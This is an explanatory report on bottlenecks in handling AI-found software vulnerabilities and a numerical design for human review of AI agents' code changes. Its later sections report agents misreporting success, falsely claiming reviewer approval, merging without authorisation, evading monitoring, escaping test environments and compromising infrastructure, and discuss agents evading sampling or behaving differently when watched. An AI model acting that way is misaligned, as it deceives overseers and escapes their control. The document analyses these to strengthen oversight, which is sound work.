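Testing is the scarce step, because the testers can handle only 16 fixes a week and their queue grows by four fixes a week. Doubling the number of people who check reports would not get any more fixes installed. The company has enough hours overall, with 250 needed and 295 available, so it could move 30 hours a week from writing to testing if the staff have the right skills. Alternatively, it could automate part of the testing. If that cut the time per fix from five hours to three, testing utilisation would fall to 0.75, and checking reports would become the busiest step.

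Lack of time doesn't explain every delay. A finished patch may go uninstalled because a manager has to approve it or because nobody wants to risk an outage. Kearns suggests that leaders ask how much of their backlog exists because patching feels risky. A company can find out by recording a reason for every overdue fix, such as "no patch exists", "no time", "might break something" or "nobody is responsible". That last reason may be common. In the survey Kearns describes, 43% of teams with a dedicated security team or role for AI threats fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of teams without one, though better-run organisations may be more likely to create such roles.

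The company can test its diagnosis by adding a few people to the suspected step for a month and counting how many fixes reach the machines that need them. The number of findings checked is a poor measure, because extra checkers will raise it even if checking was never the problem.

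## Will the flood pass?

An organisation that knows which step is short of people still has to decide how long it will need extra staff. If AI tools are finding many years' worth of old flaws at once, it can borrow staff for a few months. If findings will keep coming at this rate, borrowed staff will only delay the problem, and the organisation has to change what it accepts, how it checks findings or how it builds its software.

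### A stock that runs down

The hopeful view treats hidden flaws as a fixed stock. Suppose a program has 1,000 of them, AI tools find 0.5% of the remaining ones each day, and maintainers can handle three a day. On the first day the tools find five, so the backlog grows by two. But every discovery leaves fewer flaws to find. After *t* days,

flaws still hidden = 1,000 × e^(−0.005*t*)

backlog = 1,000 × (1 − e^(−0.005*t*)) − 3*t*.

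The backlog stops growing on about day 102 (ln(1,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 0.005), when 600 flaws are left to find and the tools find only three a day. By then the tools have found 400 flaws and maintainers have handled 306, so about 94 are waiting. The backlog clears near day 225.

Temporary help works well in this case. If it let maintainers handle four flaws a day, the backlog would peak at about 21 and clear by day 93.

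The program could still be unsafe once the inbox is empty. On day 225 about 325 flaws are still hidden, and an attacker with a better tool might find them.

### New layers, new code and wider rules

A better model can find flaws that earlier ones could not. Suppose that on day 225, just as the backlog clears, a new model arrives that can find another 1,000 flaws. The tools now find more than six flaws a day, and the second backlog peaks at about 250, well above the first.

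By jgamblin's count, Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and a newer model found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla also searched harder the second time, so the newer model does not explain the whole increase. A comparison on the same targets gives a smaller difference. Aggarwal and Singh report in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* that, across some 7,000 entry points in open-source software, Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds and Mythos Preview caused 595.

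New code adds flaws too. The table assumes that developers add them at a steady rate and that tools find them as easily as the old ones:

| New flaws per day | Largest backlog | Backlog clears |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | Day 225 |
| 1 | 123 | Day 319 |
| 2 | 180 | Day 564 |
| 3 | Levels off near 400 | Never |
| 4 | Grows by about one a day | Never |

In the long run, the tools find flaws as fast as developers add them, so the original 1,000 stop mattering. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a count of 19,671 changes while Linux 7.4 was open to new work. If only one change in a hundred introduced a flaw, that release alone would add nearly 200.

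The stock also grows when people widen the definition of a flaw. If a broader definition doubled the stock to 2,000, the backlog would peak at about 678, seven times as high, because maintainers would still handle only three a day. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg describes an "almost infinite number" of ways to combine curl's options, and expects AI tools to try them all. If every odd result counted as a vulnerability, curl's stock would have no practical limit. Curl has adopted a stricter standard, which makes its stock smaller.

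### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Security researchers were arguing about how many vulnerabilities software contains long before AI tools could search for them. About a decade ago, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether they are sparse or dense. If a program has six, fixing one removes a sixth of the openings an attacker could use. If it has 6,000, fixing one makes almost no difference, and the developers would do better to change how they write the program.

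Dan Geer, another security researcher, proposed estimating the number of flaws the way biologists count frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs, marks them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches 62, six of them marked. Since about a tenth of the second catch is marked, the 41 marked frogs are probably about a tenth of the frogs in the pond, so the pond holds around 424 (41 × 62 ÷ 6). With software, two teams search separately and count the flaws that both found.

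A second method suits flaws that developers fix between searches. If each search finds the same share of what is there, the drop from the first catch, *n*₁, to the second, *n*₂, reveals that share, and the original stock was

*n*₁² ÷ (*n*₁ − *n*₂).

If one round of searching finds 80 flaws and the next finds 60 more, the decline implies a total of 320. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for HackerOne, imagine an AI system that finds 800 and then 720, which implies a total of 8,000. They conclude that flaws were dense all along and that older methods were too weak to show it.

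Their numbers are hypothetical, and the estimate is very sensitive to small changes when the two catches are close in size. A second catch of 760 instead of 720 would double the estimate to 16,000, while 680 would cut it to about 5,300. Both methods also assume that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, searchers find the easy ones first, and different searchers tend to find the same ones, which makes the estimates too low.

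The duplicate reports at curl and on the Linux security list suggest that the flood may pass. If today's tools were drawing at random from an enormous stock of bugs, they would seldom report the same one on the same day. Most likely, software has a great many flaws, but each generation of tools can find only some of them. A project could then work through what one generation finds and be flooded again when the next arrives.

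When flaws are dense, removing a whole class of them does more good than fixing them one at a time. September's severe curl flaw came from a leftover pointer to memory the program had already released. For some years curl's developers have been replacing such pointers with identifiers that the program looks up when it needs them, which is slightly slower but safer. Stenberg thinks that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented the flaw, but that rewriting curl in one would be slow and create many new problems.

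### Has the Linux flood turned?

The most hopeful sign came from Linus Torvalds on 8 November, in his message accompanying the second test version of Linux 7.4. As quoted in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026), he said developers were fixing bugs in BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, faster than new reports arrived. He thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that "we *may* be starting to see the tide starting to turn". Hendrix and Faler list a headline from The Register that Torvalds saw signs the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked, which is a stronger claim than he made.

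So the remark was about a backlog in one part of the kernel. A backlog shrinks when fewer reports come in, as in the model, but also when developers fix bugs faster. Torvalds wrote that AI fixes had driven much of the work in that version, so faster fixing may well be the reason. If so, BPF's developers have caught up even though the flood hasn't passed.

The patches themselves kept coming. In May, Torvalds suspected "the same continued pattern of more patches than usual" (*Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2*, 2026). By August he was calling oversized test versions a "new normal", TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reported. Two weeks after the hopeful message, he described the fourth test version of 7.4 as enormous (González, 2026, *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4*). The fifth, at the end of November, brought another very large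 number of fixes (González, 2026, *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones*).

Not all of this growth is due to AI. Torvalds's other explanation is that people expect 7.4 to be the next version with long-term support and want their work in it (Rudra, 2026, *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*). Much of the first test version's size came from a tool that makes the same small edit in many files.

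Future patch counts will be harder to interpret because Torvalds is now limiting late patches. *Megjelent a Linux 7.4-rc5* (lacyc3, 2026) gives his message in Hungarian. In it, he warns that he will send back fixes for old, non-critical problems if they arrive late in a release, and notes that AI code review inspired some of these fixes. Late patches may therefore become rarer even if the number of flaws doesn't fall.

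Some kernel developers are less hopeful. A reviewer of the kernel's memory management code stepped down over poor AI-written patches, saying "we're only at the start of this", according to *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (Tom's Hardware). The complaint is about bad patches rather than accurate reports, but both take up the same people's time.

### What curl and the sender expect

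When curl changed its rules in October, Stenberg wrote that the team did not expect the flood to ease "within the next several months". In the slides for his talk that month, he predicted that the load would increase, but added that "Eventually the wave probably slows down".

Some of his evidence is consistent with a shrinking stock of undiscovered flaws. He notes that new findings tend to be less serious, as they would if people had found the worst flaws first. He also tracks how old each curl flaw was when somebody reported it, and says of the flaws that flooded the industry in the spring that "These bugs already existed". A flaw's age can show whether it comes from old code or new, but not whether old code is nearly free of flaws, because a better model also turns up old flaws that earlier searches missed.

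Even if AI tools stopped finding flaws today, reports could keep arriving for years. At its recent pace, Anthropic alone would need more than three and a half years to send maintainers the roughly 28,000 candidate flaws in its backlog, though many will turn out to be duplicates. Hendrix and Faler also list a November warning from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, that a "vulnerability tsunami" was a few months away.

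### The CVE count

The number of published software flaws (CVEs) grew far faster in 2026 than FIRST, an association of security response teams, had forecast. In February, FIRST expected about 59,400 for the year, with a 90% chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673 (SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026)). It also expected fewer in 2027, about 51,000. In June it raised the 2026 figure to about 66,000. The actual total passed 100,000 on 13 November. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) puts it at 109,348 by 5 December, so at November's pace it will pass the top of the February range before Christmas.

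Growth slowed sharply in the autumn, however:

| Month of 2026 | CVEs published | Change from previous month | Rated critical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June | 7,815 | +15% | 928 |
| July | 9,756 | +25% | 1,313 |
| August | 12,252 | +26% | 1,814 |
| September | 14,922 | +22% | 1,557 |
| October | 17,001 | +14% | 1,609 |
| November | 17,223 | +1% | 1,439 |

The fall in critical flaws since August is encouraging and matches Stenberg's impression. The levelling off in November is weaker evidence. November had 21 weekdays and October had 22, and most CVEs come out on weekdays, so the rate per weekday still rose by about 6%. Help Net Security adds that the count often dips because people are on holiday or ill.

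A flat count could also mean that maintainers are working at their limit. Most projects publish a CVE once they have a fix, so the count follows the rate of fixing more closely than the rate of discovery. In the finite-stock model, maintainers would publish three flaws a day from day 1 to day 225 while discoveries fell from five a day to fewer than two, so the published count would not show that the surge was passing.

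Changes in cataloguing also distort the count. In the first four months of 2026 GitHub published 4,313 CVEs, up from 785 a year earlier, largely because it assigned numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. jgamblin attributed more than half of that period's growth to GitHub and expected it to level off. Instead the monthly total tripled between April and November, so numbering old flaws is unlikely to explain most of the later rise.

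The CVE catalogue could still grow a great deal without anyone finding a new flaw. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (jericho, 2026) reports that VulnDB, a commercial database, lists more than 116,000 vulnerabilities that have no CVE. Yet at least 4,000 of the CVEs published in 2025 did not describe distinct vulnerabilities.

The evidence supports the finite-stock model more for individual pieces of software than for software as a whole. BPF may have passed its peak, but it is not clear that the kernel has, and the worldwide count is still at its highest. Maintainers of old, stable code have some reason to hope for relief, at least until the next strong AI model arrives.

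### Work that has no fixed stock

The model applies to bug reports because they describe existing flaws, and each good fix leaves one fewer. Most other AI output is different. For example, merging a pull request does not reduce the number of changes an AI agent could propose next, and may increase it, since a new feature needs tests, documentation and repairs.

Research papers and experiments prompt more research. An experiment that compares two training methods, for example, suggests others with different data, larger models or a third method. How many get run depends on their cost and on how many people want the results, and AI is lowering the cost. Until money or interest runs out, each round of research can prompt a larger one. The supply may then level off, but reviewers would still face a steady load.

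Temporary reviewers make sense for a project that will end, such as translating an old program into a new language. A company whose agents write new code every day should plan for permanent review, even if its flood of bug reports passes.

### Telling a surge from a steady state

The number of reports is a poor guide because it depends on how many people are scanning and how hard. These measurements would be more useful:

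| Measurement | If the surge is passing | If the load is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws found per hour of scanning, with the same model and code | Falls steadily | Barely changes |
| Flaws a new model finds after the old one has finished | Few | Many |
| When each flaw entered the code | Mostly years ago | Increasingly in recent releases |
| Overlap between separate scanners | Grows | Stays small |
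| Findings that meet last year's definition of a vulnerability | Fall | Stay level or rise |

A project should record these separately from its backlog, which can shrink just because the team has hired help. The second measurement matters most when a new model comes out. The project can run the old and new models on the same version of its code, at the same cost, and count the findings that only the new one produces.

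The first measurement takes a few months to become reliable. In the model, the tools find about 139 flaws in the first 30 days, 120 in the next 30 and 89 in the fourth 30-day period. Counts of this size can easily vary by ten or so by chance, so the drop between the first two periods could be luck, but the drop by the fourth almost certainly isn't. A project that hires temporary help for four months would have a fair idea by the end of whether to renew the contracts.

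## A review pipeline for AI agents, worked through with numbers

An AI company that reviews its own agents' work can combine all four answers, because it controls both the agents and the people who check them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for an Australian government department, calls this "singular governance", meaning that one organisation governs every agent in the system and can act on the whole system by itself. The company can therefore stop its agents whenever it likes.

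### How much work agents do, and who supervises it

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of agent work per person per day. A researcher who spent the whole day checking it would have 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. A November 2026 OpenAI report with the same title put the median at $2,400, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day.

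The agents also finish more of their tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for October. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They did better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

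People still steer the agents a good deal. Over roughly the first half of the year, someone at OpenAI intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Bodkin and colleagues point out that you can't tell from this number whether the person understood the code or only reacted when something failed.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it.

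Outsiders have closely examined Anthropic's AI development once. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, which would help.

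Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has proposed a level for any of these measurements at which it would slow down. The figures above also omit how many minutes people spend on each change and what share of errors they miss, which are the two numbers that matter most for review. The pipeline below therefore uses invented numbers throughout.

### Sorting a thousand changes a day

In a hypothetical laboratory, agents submit 1,000 changes a day. Ten reviewers each have five hours a day for review, or 3,000 minutes in total. Spending 20 minutes on every change would take 20,000 minutes a day, which would require 67 reviewers.

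The laboratory instead sorts changes by what they affect. A change to a plotting script is low-risk, and one command can undo it. Changes to shared research code are medium-risk. Changes to training recipes, access permissions or the monitoring system are high-risk, as is anything that deletes data or contacts the outside world. An ordinary program assigns the risk level based on the files and permissions involved, not the agent's description of the change. Every change must come with tests and a short explanation, because 20 minutes would not be enough to review it without them.

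| Tier | Changes per day | Treatment | Human reviews | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-risk and reversible | 800 | Goes in at once; people check a random 2% afterwards | 16 | 20 | 320 |
| Middle | 170 | An AI reviewer reads all of them and passes 20% to people | 34 | 20 | 680 |
| High-risk | 30 | A person reviews every one | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| All | 1,000 | | 80 | | 2,200 |

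Utilisation is 73%. The 800 spare minutes would cover twenty extra high-risk changes on a busy day, but some of that time goes to second reviews of changes that reviewers sent back. With the error rates assumed below, second reviews take about 220 minutes a day and raise utilisation to 81%.

### Which errors get through

Assume 2% of low-risk changes, 5% of medium-risk changes and 10% of high-risk changes are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the errors in sampled low-risk changes. For medium-risk changes, the AI reviewer flags 80% of the wrong ones and people confirm 90% of the errors it flags, so together they catch 72%. Spending forty minutes reviewing each high-risk change catches 80% of the errors. An uncaught error does 1 unit of harm in a low-risk change, 10 in a medium-risk change and 100 in a high-risk change.

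| Tier | Wrong changes per day | Share caught | Escaped errors | Harm per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-risk | 16 | 1.4% | 15.8 | 16 |
| Middle | 8.5 | 72% | 2.4 | 24 |
| High-risk | 3 | 80% | 0.6 | 60 |
| All | 27.5 | | 18.8 | 100 |

About two-thirds of all errors escape, but most of them do little harm. Comparing this with other ways of using reviewers requires a rule for how detection depends on review time. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each minute of review removes the same share of the remaining risk. On that assumption, if 40 minutes leaves 20% of errors in high-risk changes, 20 minutes leaves √0.2, or about 45%.

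| Policy | Human minutes | Escaped errors | Harm per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 0 | 27.5 | 401 |
| 150 changes picked at random, 20 minutes each | 3,000 | 24.7 | 366 |
| Every change, 20 minutes each | 20,000 | 8.7 | 164 |
| The pipeline | 2,200 | 18.8 | 100 |

Reviewing everything catches twice as many errors as the pipeline but leaves more harm, because it spends half as long on the dangerous changes. This result depends heavily on the harm assigned to each tier. If a low-risk error did 10 units of harm instead of 1, the pipeline's total would rise to 242 and full review's to 208, so full review would leave less harm.

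The cheapest way to strengthen the pipeline is probably to have AI review the low tier as well. At $20 a review, that would cost $16,000 a day. If the AI reviewer found 80% of the 16 errors there and agents repaired them, each error removed would cost $1,250. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) gives some reason to think such spending pays. Herbold simulated software teams of people and agents under 432 sets of conditions and searched for the cheapest team in each. Bugs that reached users were the largest cost even for the cheapest teams, and 61% of the money spent on agents went on finding bugs. These results depend on Herbold's estimates of what a bug costs and how good agents are.

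### When the volume doubles

The pipeline uses an average of 2.2 minutes of human time per change, not counting second looks, so it reaches 100% utilisation at about 1,360 changes a day. Anthropic's main code repository grew twelvefold between May and September, doubling roughly every five weeks. If daily changes grew at that pace, the ten reviewers would be fully occupied in a little over two weeks, long before anyone could hire and train ten more.

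At 2,000 changes a day, with the same mix of risks, the work comes to 4,400 minutes and the backlog grows by 1,400 minutes every day. The laboratory could respond in several ways:

| Response | Human minutes | Utilisation | Harm per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the rules and the staff | 4,400 | 147% | Backlog grows without limit |
| Halve the time for every review | 2,200 | 73% | 377 |
| Hire ten more reviewers | 4,400 | 73% | 199 |
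| Let agents fix what the AI reviewer flags in the middle tier | 2,720 | 91% | 213 |
| Hold the agents to 1,160 changes a day | 2,550 | 85% | 115 |

Of the options that keep the queue stable, halving the review time is the worst. Harm nearly quadruples although volume only doubles. A manager who watched only the queue would see no change, because utilisation stays at 73%.

The fourth response takes people out of the middle tier. It also keeps the low-risk sample at 16 changes a day instead of letting it double, but this doesn't make the sample less precise. If agents correctly repair four-fifths of the flagged errors, the result is almost as good as doubling the staff. But agents would also rework about 54 sound changes a day that the AI reviewer wrongly flagged, and they may break some. Second looks at high-risk changes would bring utilisation to 97%, so this response works only once.

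After that, the laboratory has to hire, slow the agents down or accept more harm. It should give up human review of the middle tier before it shortens any high-risk review. If the extra changes are not worth much, it should pause agents before doing either. Limiting the agents to 1,160 changes a day means 840 fewer changes. Whether that loss matters depends on what the changes were for, and the people who review them are seldom the ones who asked for them.

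### Limits on reviewers and pauses for agents

Permission prompts show what can happen when nobody limits the requests a person receives. Coding agents can ask their user before running a command, and Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) collects figures that Anthropic published about its own product, along with a trial of 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97% of prompts. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automated check caught 89%. Answering a prompt takes seconds, so the human catch rate is weak evidence of how people perform in a 40-minute review. Anthropic also released the numbers when it made the automated check the default, a decision they support. Even so, a 13.6% catch rate suggests that an unlimited stream of approval requests is a poor use of people's time.

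In the pipeline, each reviewer handles three high-risk changes and about five others a day, which takes 220 of the 300 minutes available. The laboratory could limit each person to 240 minutes and four high-risk reviews a day. Work above the limit would stay in the queue, where managers can see it, so reviewers would not have to hurry. Changes need a size limit too. At 200 lines an hour, the rate that Kemerer and Paulk's data support, a 40-minute high-risk review covers about 130 lines, so an agent with a longer high-risk change would have to split it or book more time.

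Those limits protect the reviewers, but the queue still grows unless something stops the agents. Engineers use the term *backpressure* for making producers wait when a queue is full. The laboratory could pause agents when the queue reaches 3,000 minutes of work, which is one day's review capacity, and restart them when it falls to 1,500. With 2,000 changes a day and the original rules, the first pause would come after about two days. Agents would then alternate between stopping for half a day and working for a little over a day. They would average 1,360 changes a day, which is the number the reviewers can handle.

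The pause has to stop agents from starting work, not just from submitting it. Otherwise they would finish hundreds of changes during the pause and submit them all when it ended. Retries need to count as well. Jarmak warns that unrestricted retries add load just when capacity has fallen, and an agent that resubmits a rejected change five times uses as much review time as five agents. Paused agents could improve the tests on changes already in the queue, which would shorten those reviews.

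OpenAI's experience in the summer shows that a laboratory can pause work, but also that other work can replace much of what it paused. After discovering on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that training runs on, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further. Astra's share of the computing for this kind of training fell by 59% the next week, but researchers ran other models instead, which made up for about 85% of the drop. In the pipeline, agents barred from submitting high-risk changes would likewise turn to low-risk ones. That is harmless if those changes are useful and correctly sorted, but the laboratory should still limit total review minutes as well as the minutes for each tier.

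### Separate clocks for urgent findings

The laboratory needs a separate queue for urgent findings, with its own deadline and staff, so that neither a pause nor a backlog of 30 training-recipe changes delays a warning that an agent is deleting files. One of the ten reviewers could be on call each day and spend the time between alerts reviewing the random sample of low-risk changes, which can wait until the next day.

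The deadlines might be 15 minutes for an alert about an agent's behaviour, two hours for a fix to a system under attack, one working day for a high-risk change and a week for a sampled one. The 15 minutes should start when the system raises the alert, even if nobody has looked at it yet.

An agent can still do a lot in fifteen minutes, so software has to act first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check for models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a good division of labour because wrongly stopping a test does little harm, and the person can take their time deciding whether the alarm was real.

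Looking back through old records is much slower. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents in which models had reached the open internet, its first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years, so Anthropic used its own models for much of the work. One incident from January was discovered only in August.

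### Seeded errors and the rate of detection

The whole harm calculation depends on detection rates that a laboratory would not know but could estimate with seeded errors. If each reviewer received two seeded errors a week, the team would see 80 in four weeks, which would take 3 to 5% of its review time. With a true catch rate of 70%, 80 errors are enough to measure the team's rate to within ten percentage points. Each reviewer would see only eight, which is far too few to judge individual performance.

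Seeds for the AI reviewer take only computing time, so the laboratory can use hundreds a day. It can also seed the sorting program with dangerous changes disguised as routine ones. Bodkin and colleagues describe a more demanding version, in which an organisation directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and sees whether its actual oversight would catch the attempt. Chan and colleagues call this oversight red-teaming.

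The measured catch rate depends on the mix of seeds. Suppose half the seeds are obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and half are subtle ones, of which they catch 40%. The raw catch rate is 65%. If four-fifths of real errors are subtle, reviewers catch only 50% of all real errors. The laboratory therefore has to weight the catch rate for each kind of error by how common that kind is in real incidents.

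Reviewers also need to be told quickly when an error was a seed, so that nobody wastes time repairing it, and the system that merges changes must block every seed even if a reviewer approves it. A falling catch rate is then the best signal that the load limits are too high. The laboratory would reduce the number of reviews per person before investigating the cause, since it can reverse that change the next day.

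### Undoing a bad change

Accepting 800 changes a day without review makes sense only if the laboratory can undo them. *Rollback* means returning the system to its state before a change. This is hard when 50 later changes build on the bad one, so the laboratory should keep low-risk changes small and separate. It should also regularly roll back a few good changes to confirm that rollback still works.

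Agents must not be able to reach the recovery system. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the main data and the data needed for recovery. A warning in the agent's instructions would not have helped, because the agent's permissions determine how much it can destroy.

Rolling back a change does not always undo its effects. If a model has been trained on a flawed dataset, restoring the old dataset does not fix the model. Bodkin and colleagues note that the model has to be retrained, and that nobody may notice the flaw. A small change to a data filter can therefore be trivial to reverse within an hour but very expensive to reverse a month later. Such changes belong in the high-risk tier as soon as a large training run is due to use them.

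### Testing people and agents under one policy

Before relying on the pipeline, the laboratory could test it with READY, the method that Chatrath and colleagues applied to medical audits. READY measures the people and the AI system together. An *oversight policy* states when a person steps in, for example whenever the AI reviewer's confidence falls below a certain level. The method looks for the policy π that

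minimises *C*(π), subject to *R*(π) ≥ *Y*,

where *C* is the average cost per case, including human time, *R* is the share of cases that end up right, and *Y* is the target.

The laboratory would first collect representative changes for which it knows the right verdict, then run its agents on them and save everything. If people only accept or reject finished work, it can replay the saved runs under hundreds of policies without running the agents again. It would then choose the cheapest policy that meets the target, freeze it, and test it on cases that weren't used to choose it, because the policy might just happen to suit the first set.

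The target *Y* has to be chosen carefully. In the example, 97.3% of changes are right without review and 98.1% after the pipeline. If *Y* were 97%, reviewing nothing would meet it with the least effort, even though the pipeline removes three-quarters of the harm. Chatrath and colleagues address this with an optional second condition that limits serious losses, such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. That condition should be compulsory for an AI laboratory.

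The team has time to test the high-risk tier by itself. If reviewers examined 200 fresh high-risk changes and four ended up wrong, the laboratory could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 5%. At 40 minutes per change, the test would take the whole team almost three days.

Replaying saved runs cannot test the parts of the pipeline that change what agents do next. No saved run shows what an agent would do after a pause, or after a rejection that sends it back to try again, so the laboratory would have to test those parts live or in a simulation. Reviewers in a test also don't face the fatigue of a long day or a backlog of 20 changes, so the test should run at the workload the laboratory expects.

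### Where the design fails

Sorting is the weakest point. Suppose that 1% of the changes in the low tier, or eight a day, are really high-risk. They contain 0.8 errors that almost nobody will see, which add 79 units of harm and bring the total from 100 to nearly 180. A mistake in one sorting rule can do as much damage as several tired reviewers. The random sample will include one of these misplaced changes about every six working days, so the people reviewing it should check whether each change was correct and in the right tier.

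Irreversible actions pose a different problem for this design, because the review comes after the harm. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation has to know the limits of its own control. A laboratory can restore its own files, but it cannot take back an email an agent has sent or a file it has uploaded to someone else's server. Jarmak recommends widening agents' authority one class of action at a time, with separate evidence for each class, and always requiring human approval for a minimum set of actions. A thousand good code changes, for example, are not evidence that an agent can safely contact outsiders.

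Merging also has to depend on the approval, because in some systems a change can go in even after a reviewer rejects it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents merged changes without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, so the rates at an AI laboratory could be quite different. Whatever the rates, the system that merges changes should itself check for the approval rather than rely on an agent's claim.

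Changes that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. If an agent spreads a dangerous alteration over ten low-risk changes, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that nobody samples any of them, and a reviewer who does see one may find nothing wrong with it. This can happen without bad intent, and Bodkin and colleagues cite work by Casserini and colleagues on "agentic entropy", a gradual drift in a system that people miss when they review one change at a time. A partial remedy is to review the combined effect of a week's changes on one part of the system. Five such reviews of two hours each would take 4% of the team's week. Comprehension audits would also help, since people have to explain a whole piece of work in them.

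The hardest case is an agent that behaves differently when it can tell that somebody is watching. Random sampling after changes have gone in helps because the agent cannot know beforehand which ones people will pick. But if reviewers sample only 2% of changes, an agent that slipped one harmful change a day into the low tier would go 50 days on average before a reviewer caught one. Agents should therefore have no permissions in the low tier that would let them do serious damage.

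The READY test is more vulnerable, because an agent may recognise the test cases and take more care with them. The laboratory can build the cases from real past work and compare the results with the live sample. If agents make errors in 1% of test cases but 3% of sampled live changes, either the cases are too easy or the agents treat them differently, and either way the laboratory should stop relying on the test. If the two rates matched, that would be reassuring only about common errors. The laboratory would also have to repeat the comparison for every new model.
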